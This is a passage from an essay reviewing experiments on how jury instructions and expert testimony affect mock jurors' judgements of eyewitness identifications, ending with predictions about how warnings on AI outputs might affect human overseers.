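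A more serious problem is that the two versions may not have looked different to the jurors. Even under the standard instruction, they convicted almost equally often on both and rated the testimony as equally influential. A likely reason, according to Wise and colleagues, is that jurors tend to ignore how the police ran an identification. The researchers chose these differences because the judge covers them in the *Henderson* instruction, so a juror who had absorbed it should have noticed them. Still, everything else about the witness was the same in both versions. The judge's warning that stress can impair memory, for instance, applied equally to both, because the witness had seen a murder in each. Some loss of belief in the strong identification was therefore justified. An experiment that also varied the witnessing conditions would have tested the instruction more fairly.

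### Why jurors may discount everything

Papailiou and colleagues consider several explanations for the result. Participants rated their understanding of the judge's instructions at about 5.5 out of 6, so misunderstanding is not an obvious explanation, although people often overrate how well they understand. Jurors may instead have understood which factors matter but not how much. They learn, for example, that high stress reduces accuracy, but not how much stress counts as high. The students in the anchoring experiments had the same problem. A juror who is unsure may give the defendant the benefit of the doubt every time. But this uncertainty can only be part of the explanation, because many of the differences in this trial were clear-cut, such as five photographs versus six.

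The length of the instruction may also have mattered. The judge took about fifteen minutes to read the *Henderson* version and about five to read the standard one. Fifteen minutes is 43 percent of a 35-minute trial but 1 percent of a 25-hour one, so the effect might be weaker in a real court. Alternatively, jurors may reasonably have concluded from such a long warning about eyewitnesses that the judge doubted this one. Those who trusted the judge could then disbelieve the witness without comparing the evidence with the list of factors. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The researchers suggest having someone other than the judge deliver the same text, which should reduce skepticism if jurors are reacting to a perceived hint.

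Leverick describes an experiment by Helen Paterson, David Anderson and Richard Kemp in which a much narrower warning had a different effect. Eighty students read a transcript of a dangerous-driving trial. One witness had told the police from the start that the driver was using a phone, while another mentioned the phone only after talking to a fellow witness. All of the students received a general warning that eyewitnesses can be unreliable, and half also received a specific warning that discussion between witnesses can affect memory. The specific warning lowered belief in the witness who had changed her account but not in the consistent one. It did not change opinions about the driver's guilt, perhaps because of the other evidence. Students who received the specific warning had only one sign to look for, and it was easy to find in the transcript, whereas jurors who hear the *Henderson* instruction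 have to weigh a dozen or more factors from memory.

Papailiou and colleagues propose that judges could do some of this sorting by leaving out the warnings about lineups when the police have followed good practice. In their experiment, this would have meant reading the *Henderson* instruction only in the weak version. Judging by the table, the conviction rate would then have been 26 percent with the strong identification and 9 percent with the weak one. The warning would work because jurors would learn something about the particular case from its presence, much as users learn about a particular answer from an uncertainty display. But judges would first have to recognise a good identification procedure, and many do not know the key facts about eyewitness testimony.

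### Better perceptions without better verdicts

In *Henderson Instructions*, Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017) gave the instruction a fairer test than the earlier experiment had. They showed a simulated trial to 468 adults eligible for jury service and varied both the witnessing conditions and the identification procedures. Participants heard the *Henderson* instruction before the witness testified, afterwards, or not at all. The sample was close to the 476 people they had calculated they needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect.

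The instruction influenced how jurors perceived the identification, but these perceptions did not carry over into their verdicts. The researchers concluded that the instruction had produced overall skepticism instead of sensitivity. When witnessing conditions were poor, jurors who had heard the instruction beforehand were more likely than uninstructed jurors to think that the weapon had made the identification less accurate, and there was no such difference when conditions were good. This result suggested sensitivity, but the researchers had run many tests and suspected it was a fluke.

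Rakoff and Loftus report that both instructed groups convicted less often than the others, but Dillon and colleagues, in their own summary, say only that perceptions did not translate into verdicts. Neither account suggests that the instruction helped jurors convict more selectively. Rakoff and Loftus stress that this experiment and the one by Papailiou and colleagues are preliminary and far from conclusive.

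Members of the same group reported a similar result in a conference paper (Bergold, Jones and Penrod). Mock jurors recognized that a showup, in which the police present a witness with a single suspect, was unreliable, but they did not use this knowledge in their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, found that no version of the instruction affected verdicts. Changing the format may help, since Jones (2015), in *Sensitizing Jurors*, and Berman (2015), in *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions*, each report some gain in sensitivity from doing so.

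Part of the split may arise because verdicts are a coarse measure of belief. Jurors should convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks a witness is 60 percent likely to be right will acquit, and will still acquit if a warning lowers that figure to 30 percent. Jurors' judgement can therefore improve without changing their verdicts. This weakens the case that instructions teach jurors nothing, but courts gain little from better judgement that doesn't lead to better verdicts.

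### Skepticism as a goal

Alan Zegas, a defence lawyer who handled one of the cases that led to the *Henderson* instruction, welcomed the general fall in convictions in the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues. He argued in KCUR's radio report *A Judge's Guidance Makes Jurors Suspicious Of Any Eyewitness* that jurors should be skeptical of eyewitnesses and that it is better to free a thousand guilty people than to convict one innocent person. David Yokum, one of the researchers, called it an open question whether the effect was good or bad. He and his colleagues cite the English jurist William Blackstone, who set the ratio at ten guilty people to one innocent.

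Whether the *Henderson* instruction meets either standard depends on how many defendants are guilty. In the experiment, it lowered convictions by 14 percentage points on both kinds of evidence. If it had the same effect on guilty and innocent defendants in real trials, and 900 of every 1,000 defendants were guilty, it would spare 14 innocent people and free 126 guilty ones. That is nine guilty people freed for each innocent person spared, which Blackstone would barely accept. If 950 were guilty, the ratio would be nineteen to one, which Zegas would still accept but Blackstone would not.

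The argument is therefore reasonable for someone who gives enough weight to wrongful convictions, but it differs from the court's reason for introducing the instruction. Rabner had hoped for informed decisions, and a juror who distrusts every witness equally has not used the information. A judge is also supposed to be neutral. When Greene asked a sample of US superior court judges about her rewritten instruction, they thought it conveyed the law more effectively than the existing one but was more biased toward the defence. A state that wants fewer convictions on eyewitness evidence alone could instead require other evidence to support the identification, an option that Leverick mentions. Such a rule would apply openly to every such case and would not depend on how jurors reacted to the judge's instruction.

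## Experiments on expert witnesses and on instructions that teach

Expert witnesses on memory, the other common remedy for mistaken identifications, have raised mock jurors' sensitivity in some experiments and only made them more skeptical in others. The largest gain in sensitivity came from slides that taught students a step-by-step method for judging an identification. A few jury instructions rewritten to borrow from such lessons have also had some success.

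### Knowing what matters and using it

Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, divide a juror's sensitivity into knowledge and integration. Knowledge is an understanding of how a circumstance, such as a disguise, affects memory, and integration is the ability to reach decisions that reflect that understanding. A juror may know that disguises cause mistakes and still ignore the robber's hat when deciding on a verdict.

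Their own experiments suggest that integration is often the harder of the two. They showed a 45-minute trial about a liquor store robbery to 321 students and 129 people with experience of jury service. They varied ten details, including the robber's hat, the visibility of the gun, the delay before the lineup and how the police ran it. Participants generally recalled more than 90 percent of the witnessing conditions correctly, and the lawyers stressed the varied details in their closing arguments. Yet only the witness's confidence significantly affected verdicts across the whole sample. When she said she was 100 percent sure, 51 percent of participants convicted, compared with 37 percent when she said she was 80 percent sure. The experienced jurors also got the effect of the gun backwards, judging the identification more likely to be correct when the robber had pointed the gun at the witness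 than when he had hidden it.

### An expert who raised sensitivity

Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter then added an expert to the same trial and showed it to 538 students in twenty versions, four of which left the expert out. Under poor conditions, the robber wore a knit cap and brandished his gun, the lineup took place after fourteen days instead of two, and the police told the witness to choose without mentioning that the robber might not be in the lineup. Good conditions reversed all four details. The witness was either 80 or 100 percent confident.

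The expert described memory as a process of reconstruction and explained the effects of stress, weapons, delay and suggestive lineups. He also said that confidence is a weak sign of accuracy, and discussed how the crime and the lineup might have affected this witness's memory. The prosecutor then cross-examined him hard, pointing out that he had testified only for the defence and was earning about sixty dollars an hour. The prosecutor also pointed out that the research relied heavily on students who had watched simulated crimes, that some psychologists doubted it applied to real ones, and that nobody could know how stress had affected this particular witness.

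Penrod and Cutler report the results as effect sizes (d), which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and treat a d of 0.3 as noteworthy. This d is not the d′ of signal detection theory. The table shows how much more favourably students judged the prosecution's evidence under good conditions than under poor ones.

| Effect of good conditions on | Without an expert (d) | With an expert (d) |
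|---|---|---|
| **Credibility of the witness** | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| **Strength of the prosecution's case** | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| **Judged chance that the identification was correct** | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Students who heard the expert began to take the conditions into account, but they did not become more skeptical overall. Averaged over good and poor conditions, belief in the witness and the number of convictions barely changed. Students already understood most of what he taught. Whether or not they heard him, they rated a disguise (d = 2.30) and the police's instructions to the witness (d = 1.70) as very important. He did teach them something new about weapons and confidence.

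The gain in verdicts depended on what the expert's testimony included. When he only described the research, the effect of good conditions on verdicts was 0.94, compared with 0.20 without an expert. When he added the percentages of correct and false identifications in experiments, the effect was 0.08, and when he also rated this identification on a scale from 0 to 25, it was 0.24. The rating was 20 under good conditions and 7 under poor ones, so students could see from it which identification to trust. Assuming equal groups, about 108 students heard each kind of testimony, so each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.4. The difference between 0.94 and 0.20 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but 0.94 is the best result among four kinds of testimony.

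Two details of the experiment are reasons for some caution. The expert discussed disguises only in the trials where the robber wore one, and conditions were always poor in those trials. Some of the gain may therefore have come from an extra criticism in exactly the cases that deserved it. Also, students who heard the purely descriptive testimony believed the fully confident witness less than one who was 80 percent sure. They seem to have overcorrected after the expert told them that confidence means little.

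### The same words from a different expert

The researchers next asked whether it matters who hires the expert. They showed the trial to 290 students in six groups. One group heard the defence's expert, and another heard the same recorded answers from an expert whom the judge introduced and questioned. A third group heard the defence's expert and then one for the prosecution, who attacked the research but admitted under cross-examination that most experimental psychologists disagreed with him. The other three groups heard the *Telfaire* instruction, the instruction together with the defence's expert, or no advice.

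The court's expert made students more skeptical, lowering the conviction rate from 57 percent without advice to 30 percent. Students did not get better at telling good conditions from poor ones. The defence's expert caused no significant skepticism. He increased sensitivity by about as much as in the larger experiment, but with so few students the gain was not statistically significant. The two opposing experts also caused skepticism, with a conviction rate of 42 percent, but produced the largest gain in sensitivity and the only significant one. Adding the *Telfaire* instruction to the defence expert's testimony did not help.

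These results bear on the suggestion that jurors took New Jersey's long *Henderson* instruction as a hint that the judge doubted the witness. The court-appointed expert gave the same answers as the defence's expert but appeared to have the judge's backing, and only the court's expert made students skeptical. Penrod and Cutler suggest that students weighed the defence's expert along with the other witnesses but considered the court's expert separately. They also guess that a dispute between two experts made students think the identification must matter, and so examine it more closely. The experiment did not test either explanation, and only about 48 students received each kind of advice.

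### Later experiments disagree

Jones and colleagues also tested expert testimony in the 2017 experiment that found no effect of the *Henderson* instruction on verdicts. They assigned 452 participants to twenty versions of a videotaped trial and varied the witnessing conditions separately from the identification procedures. The expert lowered convictions whether the conditions and procedures were good or poor. Even without the expert or the instruction, participants convicted more often after good identification procedures than after poor ones, but neither intervention made them sensitive to the witnessing conditions.

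Penrod was an author of both this experiment and the one from 1989, so a difference between rival laboratories does not explain the conflict, but a difference in design might. The 1989 experiment combined a disguise, a gun, a delay and biased police instructions in a single contrast. In 2017 the expert had to improve jurors' judgement of witnessing conditions alone, or of identification procedures that they already judged fairly well. The groups were also small, at about 23 people per version, so a moderate gain could have gone undetected. But the significant fall in convictions is hard to reconcile with Penrod and Cutler's conclusion that skepticism "should not be a matter of concern".

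*The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026) supports the earlier, more hopeful result. In the experiment, 431 participants read a trial transcript with a fair or an unfair lineup. The expert testified before the eyewitness, after the eyewitness or not at all. Participants who read expert testimony were more sensitive to the reliability of the identification than those who did not. The researchers had expected early testimony to work better, since jurors would then know what to listen for, but it made participants more skeptical than late testimony did and lowered their ratings of the defendant's guilt whether the lineup was fair or not.

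How much an expert can add also depends on what jurors notice unaided. Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002) showed 800 mock jurors a trial with different flaws in the lineup. The jurors reacted when the innocent people in the lineup were badly chosen, but hardly at all when the police gave the witness biased instructions or presented the lineup in a suggestive way. Two experiments on identification procedures may therefore give different results because only one contains flaws that jurors notice unaided.

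### Iowa's presumption in favour of experts

Courts have become more willing to admit such experts. Kim reports in *Iowa Supreme Court Announces Framework for Admissibility of Expert Testimony* that 44 US states and the District of Columbia leave the decision to the trial judge. In *State v. Kepner* (2025), Iowa's Supreme Court went further and held that judges should "ordinarily" admit general expert testimony when a prosecution relies on an eyewitness, even if other evidence supports the identification.

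Two women in the case had separately reported a man who exposed himself in a car. One picked Pat Kepner out of six photographs, while the other recognised nobody. The police later visited Kepner at home, and both women then saw the body-camera video of the visit and said he was the man. At trial, each said she had "no doubt". A psychologist, Kim MacLin, was prepared to testify that repeated identification procedures and feedback from investigators can inflate a witness's confidence. The trial judge excluded her testimony as a comment on the witnesses' credibility, and the jury convicted Kepner. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the jury instruction on eyewitnesses could not replace MacLin's testimony, partly because it contained no warning that an investigation can raise a witness's confidence without improving accuracy.

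The court asked whether the testimony would help jurors understand the evidence, which is an easier test to pass than whether it would improve their verdicts. MacLin's testimony was acceptable because it was wholly general. She would not have mentioned the witnesses or connected the research to what the police had done. By contrast, the expert in the 1989 experiment discussed how the crime and the lineup might have affected the witness. Iowa's rule thus favours testimony that gives jurors knowledge but leaves them to apply it to the case, which they find harder than learning it.

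### A method instead of a list

The psychologist and lawyer Richard Wise designed a teaching aid for this harder step. The Jury Expert's *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013), by Wise and three colleagues, sets out its four steps. Jurors first ask whether the police interviewed the witness properly, for example without leading questions, and then whether they ran the lineup properly. If either procedure was substantially biased, jurors should assume that the testimony is inaccurate, unless the witness had an unusually good view or strong evidence supports the identification. Jurors consider the circumstances of the crime only if the testimony passes these two steps. Finally, they answer a few questions that lead to an overall judgement. The method gives jurors a list of factors, an order in which to consider the evidence,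 and a default conclusion.

Nell Pawlenko, Wise and two other colleagues tested the aid on 293 psychology students. Each student saw 24 slides, then read a 27-page transcript about the robbery and murder of a shop clerk. One group's slides taught the I-I-Eye method. A second group learned the five factors that the US Supreme Court listed in *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), such as the witness's view and degree of attention, and a third group learned about a juror's general duties. The transcript had a strong and a weak version, which described the same crime seen under the same conditions but differed in eleven details of how the police had handled the interview and the photographs.

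| | Convict on strong identification | Convict on weak identification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I-I-Eye method** | 55% | 16% | 39 points |
| **Supreme Court's five factors** | 27% | 36% | −9 points |
| **General duties of a juror** | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 with the I-I-Eye method and zero with the slides on general duties. The criterion was almost the same, at about 0.4 and 0.5. This is close to the ideal result, a large gain in sensitivity with no general skepticism. The size of the gain is less certain, because the 39-point advantage over the general-duties group has a margin of error of about 25 points if the groups were equal in size, with about 49 students each.

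The students' reasons fit the verdicts. Those who had learned the method often mentioned how the police had conducted the interview and the identification. The others more often complained that there was no blood or fingerprint evidence, which neither transcript mentioned.

The comparison favoured the aid, because the aid emphasised police procedures and the two transcripts differed only in those procedures. The Supreme Court's factors mostly concern what the witness saw and how sure she was, which the researchers held constant, so students who applied them had little basis for telling the transcripts apart. The experiment shows that a lesson on the relevant flaws helps people notice them, but not that the four-step method works better than a plain list of the same flaws.

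The gain also came more from trusting good identifications than from doubting bad ones, although doubting bad ones matters more for preventing wrongful convictions. Convictions were 25 points higher than in the general-duties group when the evidence was strong and 14 points lower when it was weak, though the 14-point difference was not statistically significant. Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision‐making*, found a similar imbalance without Wise's involvement. In two experiments with more than 300 people each, the aid helped participants recognise strong cases but was not particularly effective when the evidence was weak.

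Wise and his colleagues report that the method also worked in a second experiment, which added circumstantial evidence. Safer, Wise and colleagues say in *Educating jurors about eyewitness testimony in criminal cases* that other kinds of education, by contrast, generally make people skeptical of accurate and inaccurate witnesses alike. However, Papailiou and colleagues doubt that judges would agree to present slides at trial, and note that it is unclear whether the judge or an expert would deliver the lesson.

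### Rewritten instructions

Judges can more easily read out a better instruction. Jones and Penrod (2018), in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, rewrote New Jersey's instruction and gave a trial transcript to jury-eligible members of the public. The original instruction had no effect on their decisions. The rewritten one made them more sensitive to witnessing conditions than people who had received no instruction about eyewitnesses. The I-I-Eye experiment had not varied those conditions, and the expert in the 2017 experiment had not improved sensitivity to them. Jones and Penrod still want more research before courts consider using the new text.

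Jones explains the changes in her 2015 dissertation. She borrowed three features from the I-I-Eye slides: the new text was shorter, prompted jurors to think about how each factor affects accuracy, and was the same for every case instead of covering only the factors relevant to the trial. She also had jurors answer questions about the eyewitness evidence, either before or after they decided on a verdict, and the order made no difference. The dissertation and the 2018 article probably describe the same experiment, so they should count as one success.

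Other researchers limited the lesson to one cue, how confident the witness was at the lineup. Witnesses often become more confident between the lineup and the trial. Helm and Chen cite an analysis of fifteen studies in which witnesses who were at least 90 percent confident were right more than 95 percent of the time, provided the identification procedure was fair. Jurors should therefore consider the witness's confidence at the lineup and give little weight to confidence in court. The older advice that confidence means little, which the expert gave in 1989, does not distinguish between the two.

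In *Sensitizing Jurors to Eyewitness Confidence Using “Reason-Based” Judicial Instructions*, Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023) studied an instruction in which the judge makes this distinction and briefly gives the reasons for it. Unlike a bare command to be careful, the instruction tells jurors which statement to discount and which to use instead. *Keep It Simple* describes three related experiments in which potential jurors saw sets of photographs and statements of confidence from hypothetical witnesses. Without help, people treated high confidence as a sign of guilt whether the witness had expressed it immediately or only in court. Parts of the *Henderson* instruction reduced the influence of courtroom confidence, and simple directions from an expert did more to help people judge confidence by its timing.

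Teaching and warning have also been compared in England. *Evaluating witness testimony* describes the rules that the Court of Appeal adopted after a 1976 report on mistaken identifications. Judges must stop a prosecution that relies on very weak identification evidence. In other cases that depend largely on an eyewitness, they must warn the jury of a special need for caution. In an experiment with 411 mock jurors, a new training direction improved jurors' knowledge of memory, and their ability to apply it to the facts of the case, more than a basic direction did.

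### What separates the successes from the failures

Helm and Chen observe that the instructions that raised sensitivity in scripted trials all educated or trained jurors instead of giving them general warnings or information. They suggest that jurors struggle to use information unless it has a concrete meaning for the case. This fits Penrod and Cutler's finding that jurors know more than they use, but it is only a partial explanation, because the original *Henderson* instruction also describes the effects of many factors in plain terms, and the expert in the 2017 experiment was also meant to educate.

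Instructions may also need a large difference between good and bad evidence to work. In 2020, Jones, Bergold and Penrod tested eight eyewitness factors, such as a long delay, separately in two experiments. None of the factors affected jurors' decisions on its own, with or without instructions. The instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors into identifications that were extremely good or extremely poor, and many real cases probably fall between these extremes. This mixed result explains why the paper's title reports a failure although Helm and Chen list a 2020 paper by Jones and colleagues among the successes. The researchers also forgot to ask whether participants had noticed the witness's race, the weapon and the type of lineup, so it is unclear whether jurors overlooked these details or noticed and ignored them.

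A large difference in police procedures does not ensure that an instruction will work either. Papailiou and colleagues used almost the same contrast in procedures as the I-I-Eye experiment, yet the gap in convictions was only 3 points under the *Henderson* instruction, compared with 39 after the I-I-Eye slides. The slides came before the evidence and gave jurors a short procedure with a default conclusion, whereas the judge read out a long list of factors after the evidence. The I-I-Eye experiment also used students and a transcript, whereas Papailiou and colleagues used online volunteers and a video. Any of these differences could explain the result.

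The most plausible explanation is that people need a short procedure for applying what they learn, and that the evidence must differ enough for the procedure to detect the difference. Support for this is modest, because it comes mainly from comparing experiments that differed in many ways, and much of the work comes from two research groups, one around Penrod and the other around Wise. A direct test would teach everyone the same flaws, give only some people the procedure, and vary the number of flaws in the identification.

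## Tests with real eyewitnesses and with deliberating juries

Scripted trials use good or poor viewing conditions as a stand-in for whether a witness is right. But witnesses can be right under poor conditions and wrong under good ones, so a juror can apply everything an expert taught and still misjudge a witness. A few researchers have therefore used real witnesses to staged crimes. Others have studied whether discussion helps, since many mock jurors reach a verdict alone.

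### Judging people who were right or wrong

Wells, Lindsay and Tousignant (1980), in *Effects of Expert Psychological Advice on Human Performance*, tested a psychologist's advice about memory and confidence on 192 people eligible for jury service. The witnesses had seen staged crimes and were right 33, 50 or 74 percent of the time, depending on the viewing conditions.

This design tests sensitivity in two ways. Participants should believe more witnesses where conditions were good, and among witnesses to the same crime, they should believe the ones who were right. A juror who understood the conditions perfectly might believe everyone in the best group and nobody in the worst, and toss a coin for each witness in the middle one. If the groups were the same size, that juror would judge about 64 percent of the witnesses correctly. To do better, the juror would also have to tell accurate witnesses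 from inaccurate ones who saw the crime under the same conditions.

The advice removed the participants' tendency to believe too many witnesses and made them rely much less on how confident a witness seemed. But it did not reliably lead them to take better account of the conditions. Their improvement at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate improvement.

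In 2009, Kristy Martire and Richard Kemp tested more specific advice on psychology students in Australia who were judging real witnesses. Some students heard an expert testify that confidence is a good sign of accuracy, and others heard one testify that the two are unrelated. According to Helm and Chen, the students judged the witnesses correctly 63.6 percent of the time. Neither testimony appreciably affected how accurately the students judged.

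Martire's doctoral thesis, *Helping jurors to evaluate eyewitness identifications*, describes four experiments of this kind with 867 participants in total. The type of advice, whether from an expert or a judge, had no significant association with how well participants told accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, even when the expert's testimony was wrong. The 2009 article probably draws on the same research, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

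In a fifth experiment, with 145 people, Martire found that experts were no better than laypeople at classifying the witnesses. This seriously weakens the idea that jurors mainly lack expert knowledge. But much of that knowledge concerns distance, lighting, weapons and police procedure, which help little in telling apart two witnesses who watched the same crime and saw the same kind of lineup. Experts may still know which *crimes* produce unreliable witnesses, and scripted trials test whether they can pass that knowledge on.

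### A general warning and a set of accuracy rates

Helm and Chen compared a general warning with an instruction that gave jurors numbers. The materials for the experiment came from witnesses who watched a two-minute video of someone stealing a laptop while its owner took a phone call. The thief was visible for about a minute. Five minutes later, the witnesses tried to pick him out of six photographs, and they could say that he was not there. They filmed themselves choosing and answering questions, such as how sure they were, how well they had seen the thief and how good they were at remembering strangers' faces.

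The researchers selected twenty correct and twenty false identifications, half of them of a white thief and half of a Black one. Each of 487 US adults watched two correct and two false identifications, without knowing how many were correct. One group received no instruction. Another read a warning, like those judges already give, that an honest witness "convinced in his or her own mind may be wrong". It added that this is also true of a convincing witness, and even of one who recognises a defendant they know very well.

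The last group read that "under fair conditions, eyewitness confidence is predictive of accuracy" and that, on average, witnesses are right about 65 percent of the time when their confidence is low, about 75 percent when it is moderate and about 95 percent when it is high. It also read a caution that a particular identification might be more or less reliable than these averages.

Across all groups, participants believed 78 percent of the correct identifications and 37 percent of the false ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a slightly lenient criterion of about −0.2. About a quarter of participants judged all four witnesses correctly, compared with the one in sixteen expected from guessing. People can therefore judge real witnesses to some extent, but in *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, people who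 watched videos of real identifications did no better than chance.

Neither instruction reliably helped. The three groups did not differ significantly on correct identifications or on false ones. Participants who read the warning did somewhat better on false identifications and somewhat worse on correct ones, which is what a stricter criterion would produce. Those who read the accuracy rates did somewhat better on correct identifications and no differently on false ones, which would be a small gain in sensitivity if the pattern were real.

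Helm and Chen found no significant overall improvement in accuracy, but the balance between accuracy on correct and on false identifications differed significantly between groups (p = 0.035). This fits a criterion shift, but the evidence is weak because no single comparison was significant.

Neither instruction changed how participants used the witness's confidence, so the accuracy rates also failed in their immediate purpose. The researchers suggest this was because the instructions were too short and participants relied on many other cues. A longer lesson might do better, as the training direction in *Evaluating witness testimony* did in a scripted trial.

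Such a lesson could draw on the participants' explanations. Those who judged at least three of the four witnesses correctly tended to cite what the witness had said about their view, their memory for faces and the difficulty of choosing. The others more often mentioned how detailed the description was or drew inferences from hesitation. Helm and Chen therefore propose telling jurors to rely on witnesses' own statements rather than their manner. The experiment did not test this advice, so it remains a hypothesis.

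### Whether discussion helps

A jury can be more accurate than its individual members. If seven jurors each have a 63 percent chance of spotting a false identification, and their errors are independent, a majority will spot it 77 percent of the time. But jurors watch the same witness and may all be misled by the same cue. Discussion could correct this if the jurors who were right were also the most confident. In Helm and Chen's data, however, participants' confidence in their judgements of false identifications did not predict whether those judgements were correct. A confident juror who believes a mistaken witness may therefore persuade a hesitant one who doesn't.

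*Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (Bergold, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested New Jersey's *Henderson* instruction on 79 juries of five to nine people. The juries watched a re-enacted trial for attempted rape and then deliberated. The researchers varied the witnessing conditions, the identification procedures and whether the judge gave the instruction. The instruction did not change the verdicts of individual jurors or of juries.

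The juries convicted more often when the police had used good identification procedures than when they had used poor ones. But they also convicted more often when witnessing conditions were poor, such as when a weapon was present. Experienced jurors in Penrod and Cutler's scripted trial had likewise misjudged the effect of a gun. The juries discussed witnessing conditions *more* when these were poor, so they seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from the conditions, or none, rather than overlooked them.

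With only 79 juries, Bergold and colleagues cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If half of the juries heard the instruction, the margin of error on the difference in conviction rates could be as large as 22 percentage points. Still, this is the most realistic test of the *Henderson* instruction so far, and it provides no evidence that jurors make better use of a long list of factors when they can discuss it.

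### How the advice about confidence changed

Some psychologists tested how to deliver the advice, and others found that part of it was misleading. In 1989, Penrod and Cutler expressed the common view that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. Courts adopted this view. Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and the *Henderson* instruction called confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

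*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) argued that most of the older research had used an unsuitable statistic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be low even when accuracy climbs steeply with confidence. In three of the older experiments, the correlation averaged 0.37, so confidence accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in accuracy. Yet in the same data, accuracy rose from 61 percent at the lowest confidence level to 97 percent at the highest.

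They also changed what counted as an error. Fillers are the people in a lineup whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks one is wrong, but the police know this and will not prosecute that person. A court needs to know how often witnesses are right when they pick the *suspect*. Most experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells estimated how often one would have been picked. They took the wrong picks from lineups without the culprit and divided them by the number of people in the lineup. Suppose witnesses at one level of confidence make four correct picks for every wrong one. With six people in the lineup, the ratio becomes 24 to one, and accuracy rises from 80 to 96 percent.

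The table gives approximate averages from fifteen studies, counted in this way.

| Witness's confidence at the lineup | Identifications of the suspect that were correct |
|---|---|
| **0–20%** | 64% |
| **30–40%** | 75% |
| **50–60%** | 80% |
| **70–80%** | 90% |
| **90–100%** | 97% |

These rates depend on how often the culprit is in the lineup, which is half the time in most such experiments. Police may be right about their suspect less often. If only a quarter of lineups contained the culprit and witnesses behaved the same way, the top figure would fall to about 92 percent and the bottom figure to about 37 percent.

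The rates also apply only to a first identification under what Wixted and Wells call "pristine" conditions. The lineup contains one suspect, who does not stand out. The officer in charge does not know who the suspect is, warns the witness that the culprit may be absent, and records the witness's confidence immediately. When researchers made an innocent suspect stand out by using a slightly altered photograph of the culprit, highly confident witnesses were right only about 70 percent of the time.

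Witnesses can become more confident between the identification and the trial. A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises witnesses' confidence in a mistaken choice by about one standard deviation. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes the case of Uriah Courtney, whom a teenage victim of sexual assault picked from a set of photographs. She called his photograph "most similar" and put her confidence at 60 percent, but at the trial she was sure. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA evidence excluded him.

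A juror who follows the old advice to disregard confidence would ignore that first hesitation, which was the best sign of a mistake. The warning could therefore discredit accurate witnesses and also harm the innocent defendants it was meant to protect. The new findings also change the interpretation of the 1980 experiment. Wells and colleagues regarded less reliance on confidence as an improvement, but if the witnesses' confidence was somewhat informative, the advice may have led jurors to disregard a useful cue.

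Researchers still disagree about how far the new view extends. According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments showed how easily suggestion alters memory, thinks Wixted overstates memory's accuracy. But in a survey of memory experts published in 2025, 90 percent agreed that confidence can be informative if the police follow best practice and record it immediately. The Bristol thesis *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* supports the majority. It reanalyzes more than 58,000 identifications and finds that confident and fast choices were consistently more than 90 percent accurate.

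Researchers disagree most about whether high confidence indicates accuracy when witnessing conditions are poor. Giacona and colleagues reanalysed records of real police lineups and found that 87 percent of high-confidence identifications were of the suspect rather than a filler when the witness had a good view, compared with 71 percent when the view was poor. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* questions the relevance of this measure, which does not show how many of the suspects were guilty. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, an experiment with a more realistic staged event, high confidence did not predict accuracy in either adults or children. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to an individual case.

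Helm and Chen's experiment shows how easily such accuracy rates can be used in a setting they don't fit. Their instruction took its rates from Wixted and Wells, who had counted only about one in six of the wrong picks from lineups without the culprit. In Helm and Chen's experiment, any such pick could serve as a false identification. Even the least confident witnesses were supposedly right 65 percent of the time, so participants who took the rates at face value would have believed all four witnesses they saw, two of whom were wrong. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether well-matched accuracy rates would help.

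A general warning that honest witnesses can be mistaken does not go out of date, but an instruction that names a cue, such as the witness's confidence, can be wrong about that cue and has to be revised when the research changes. Revising it is slow, and researchers lose some credibility. Laura Mickes, a psychologist who works with Wixted, told BBC Science Focus that police officers get irritated when they hear that confidence matters after all. The United Kingdom still does not recommend that police record a witness's confidence.

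## What the courtroom findings predict for warnings about AI

The courtroom experiments suggest six predictions about AI, some much better supported than others. Each one below comes with a finding that would refute it.

Researchers have to measure sensitivity with d′, because the gap between the percentages of right and wrong outputs accepted can change even when sensitivity does not. In the worked example, a warning that changed only the overseer's criterion widened this gap from 15 points to 24. A researcher who looked only at the gap would mistake the change for better judgement.

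### 1. General disclaimers will change nothing or lower all acceptance

Judges' warnings about eyewitnesses mostly either left verdicts unchanged or reduced convictions whether the identification was good or bad. Warnings about other evidence can also make jurors more doubtful. Ribbers and Henneberg (2018) tested 174 mock jurors, and those who read an instruction about ear-print evidence gave much less severe verdicts than those who did not. This comparison shows that the instruction added doubt, but not whether jurors doubted the right evidence.

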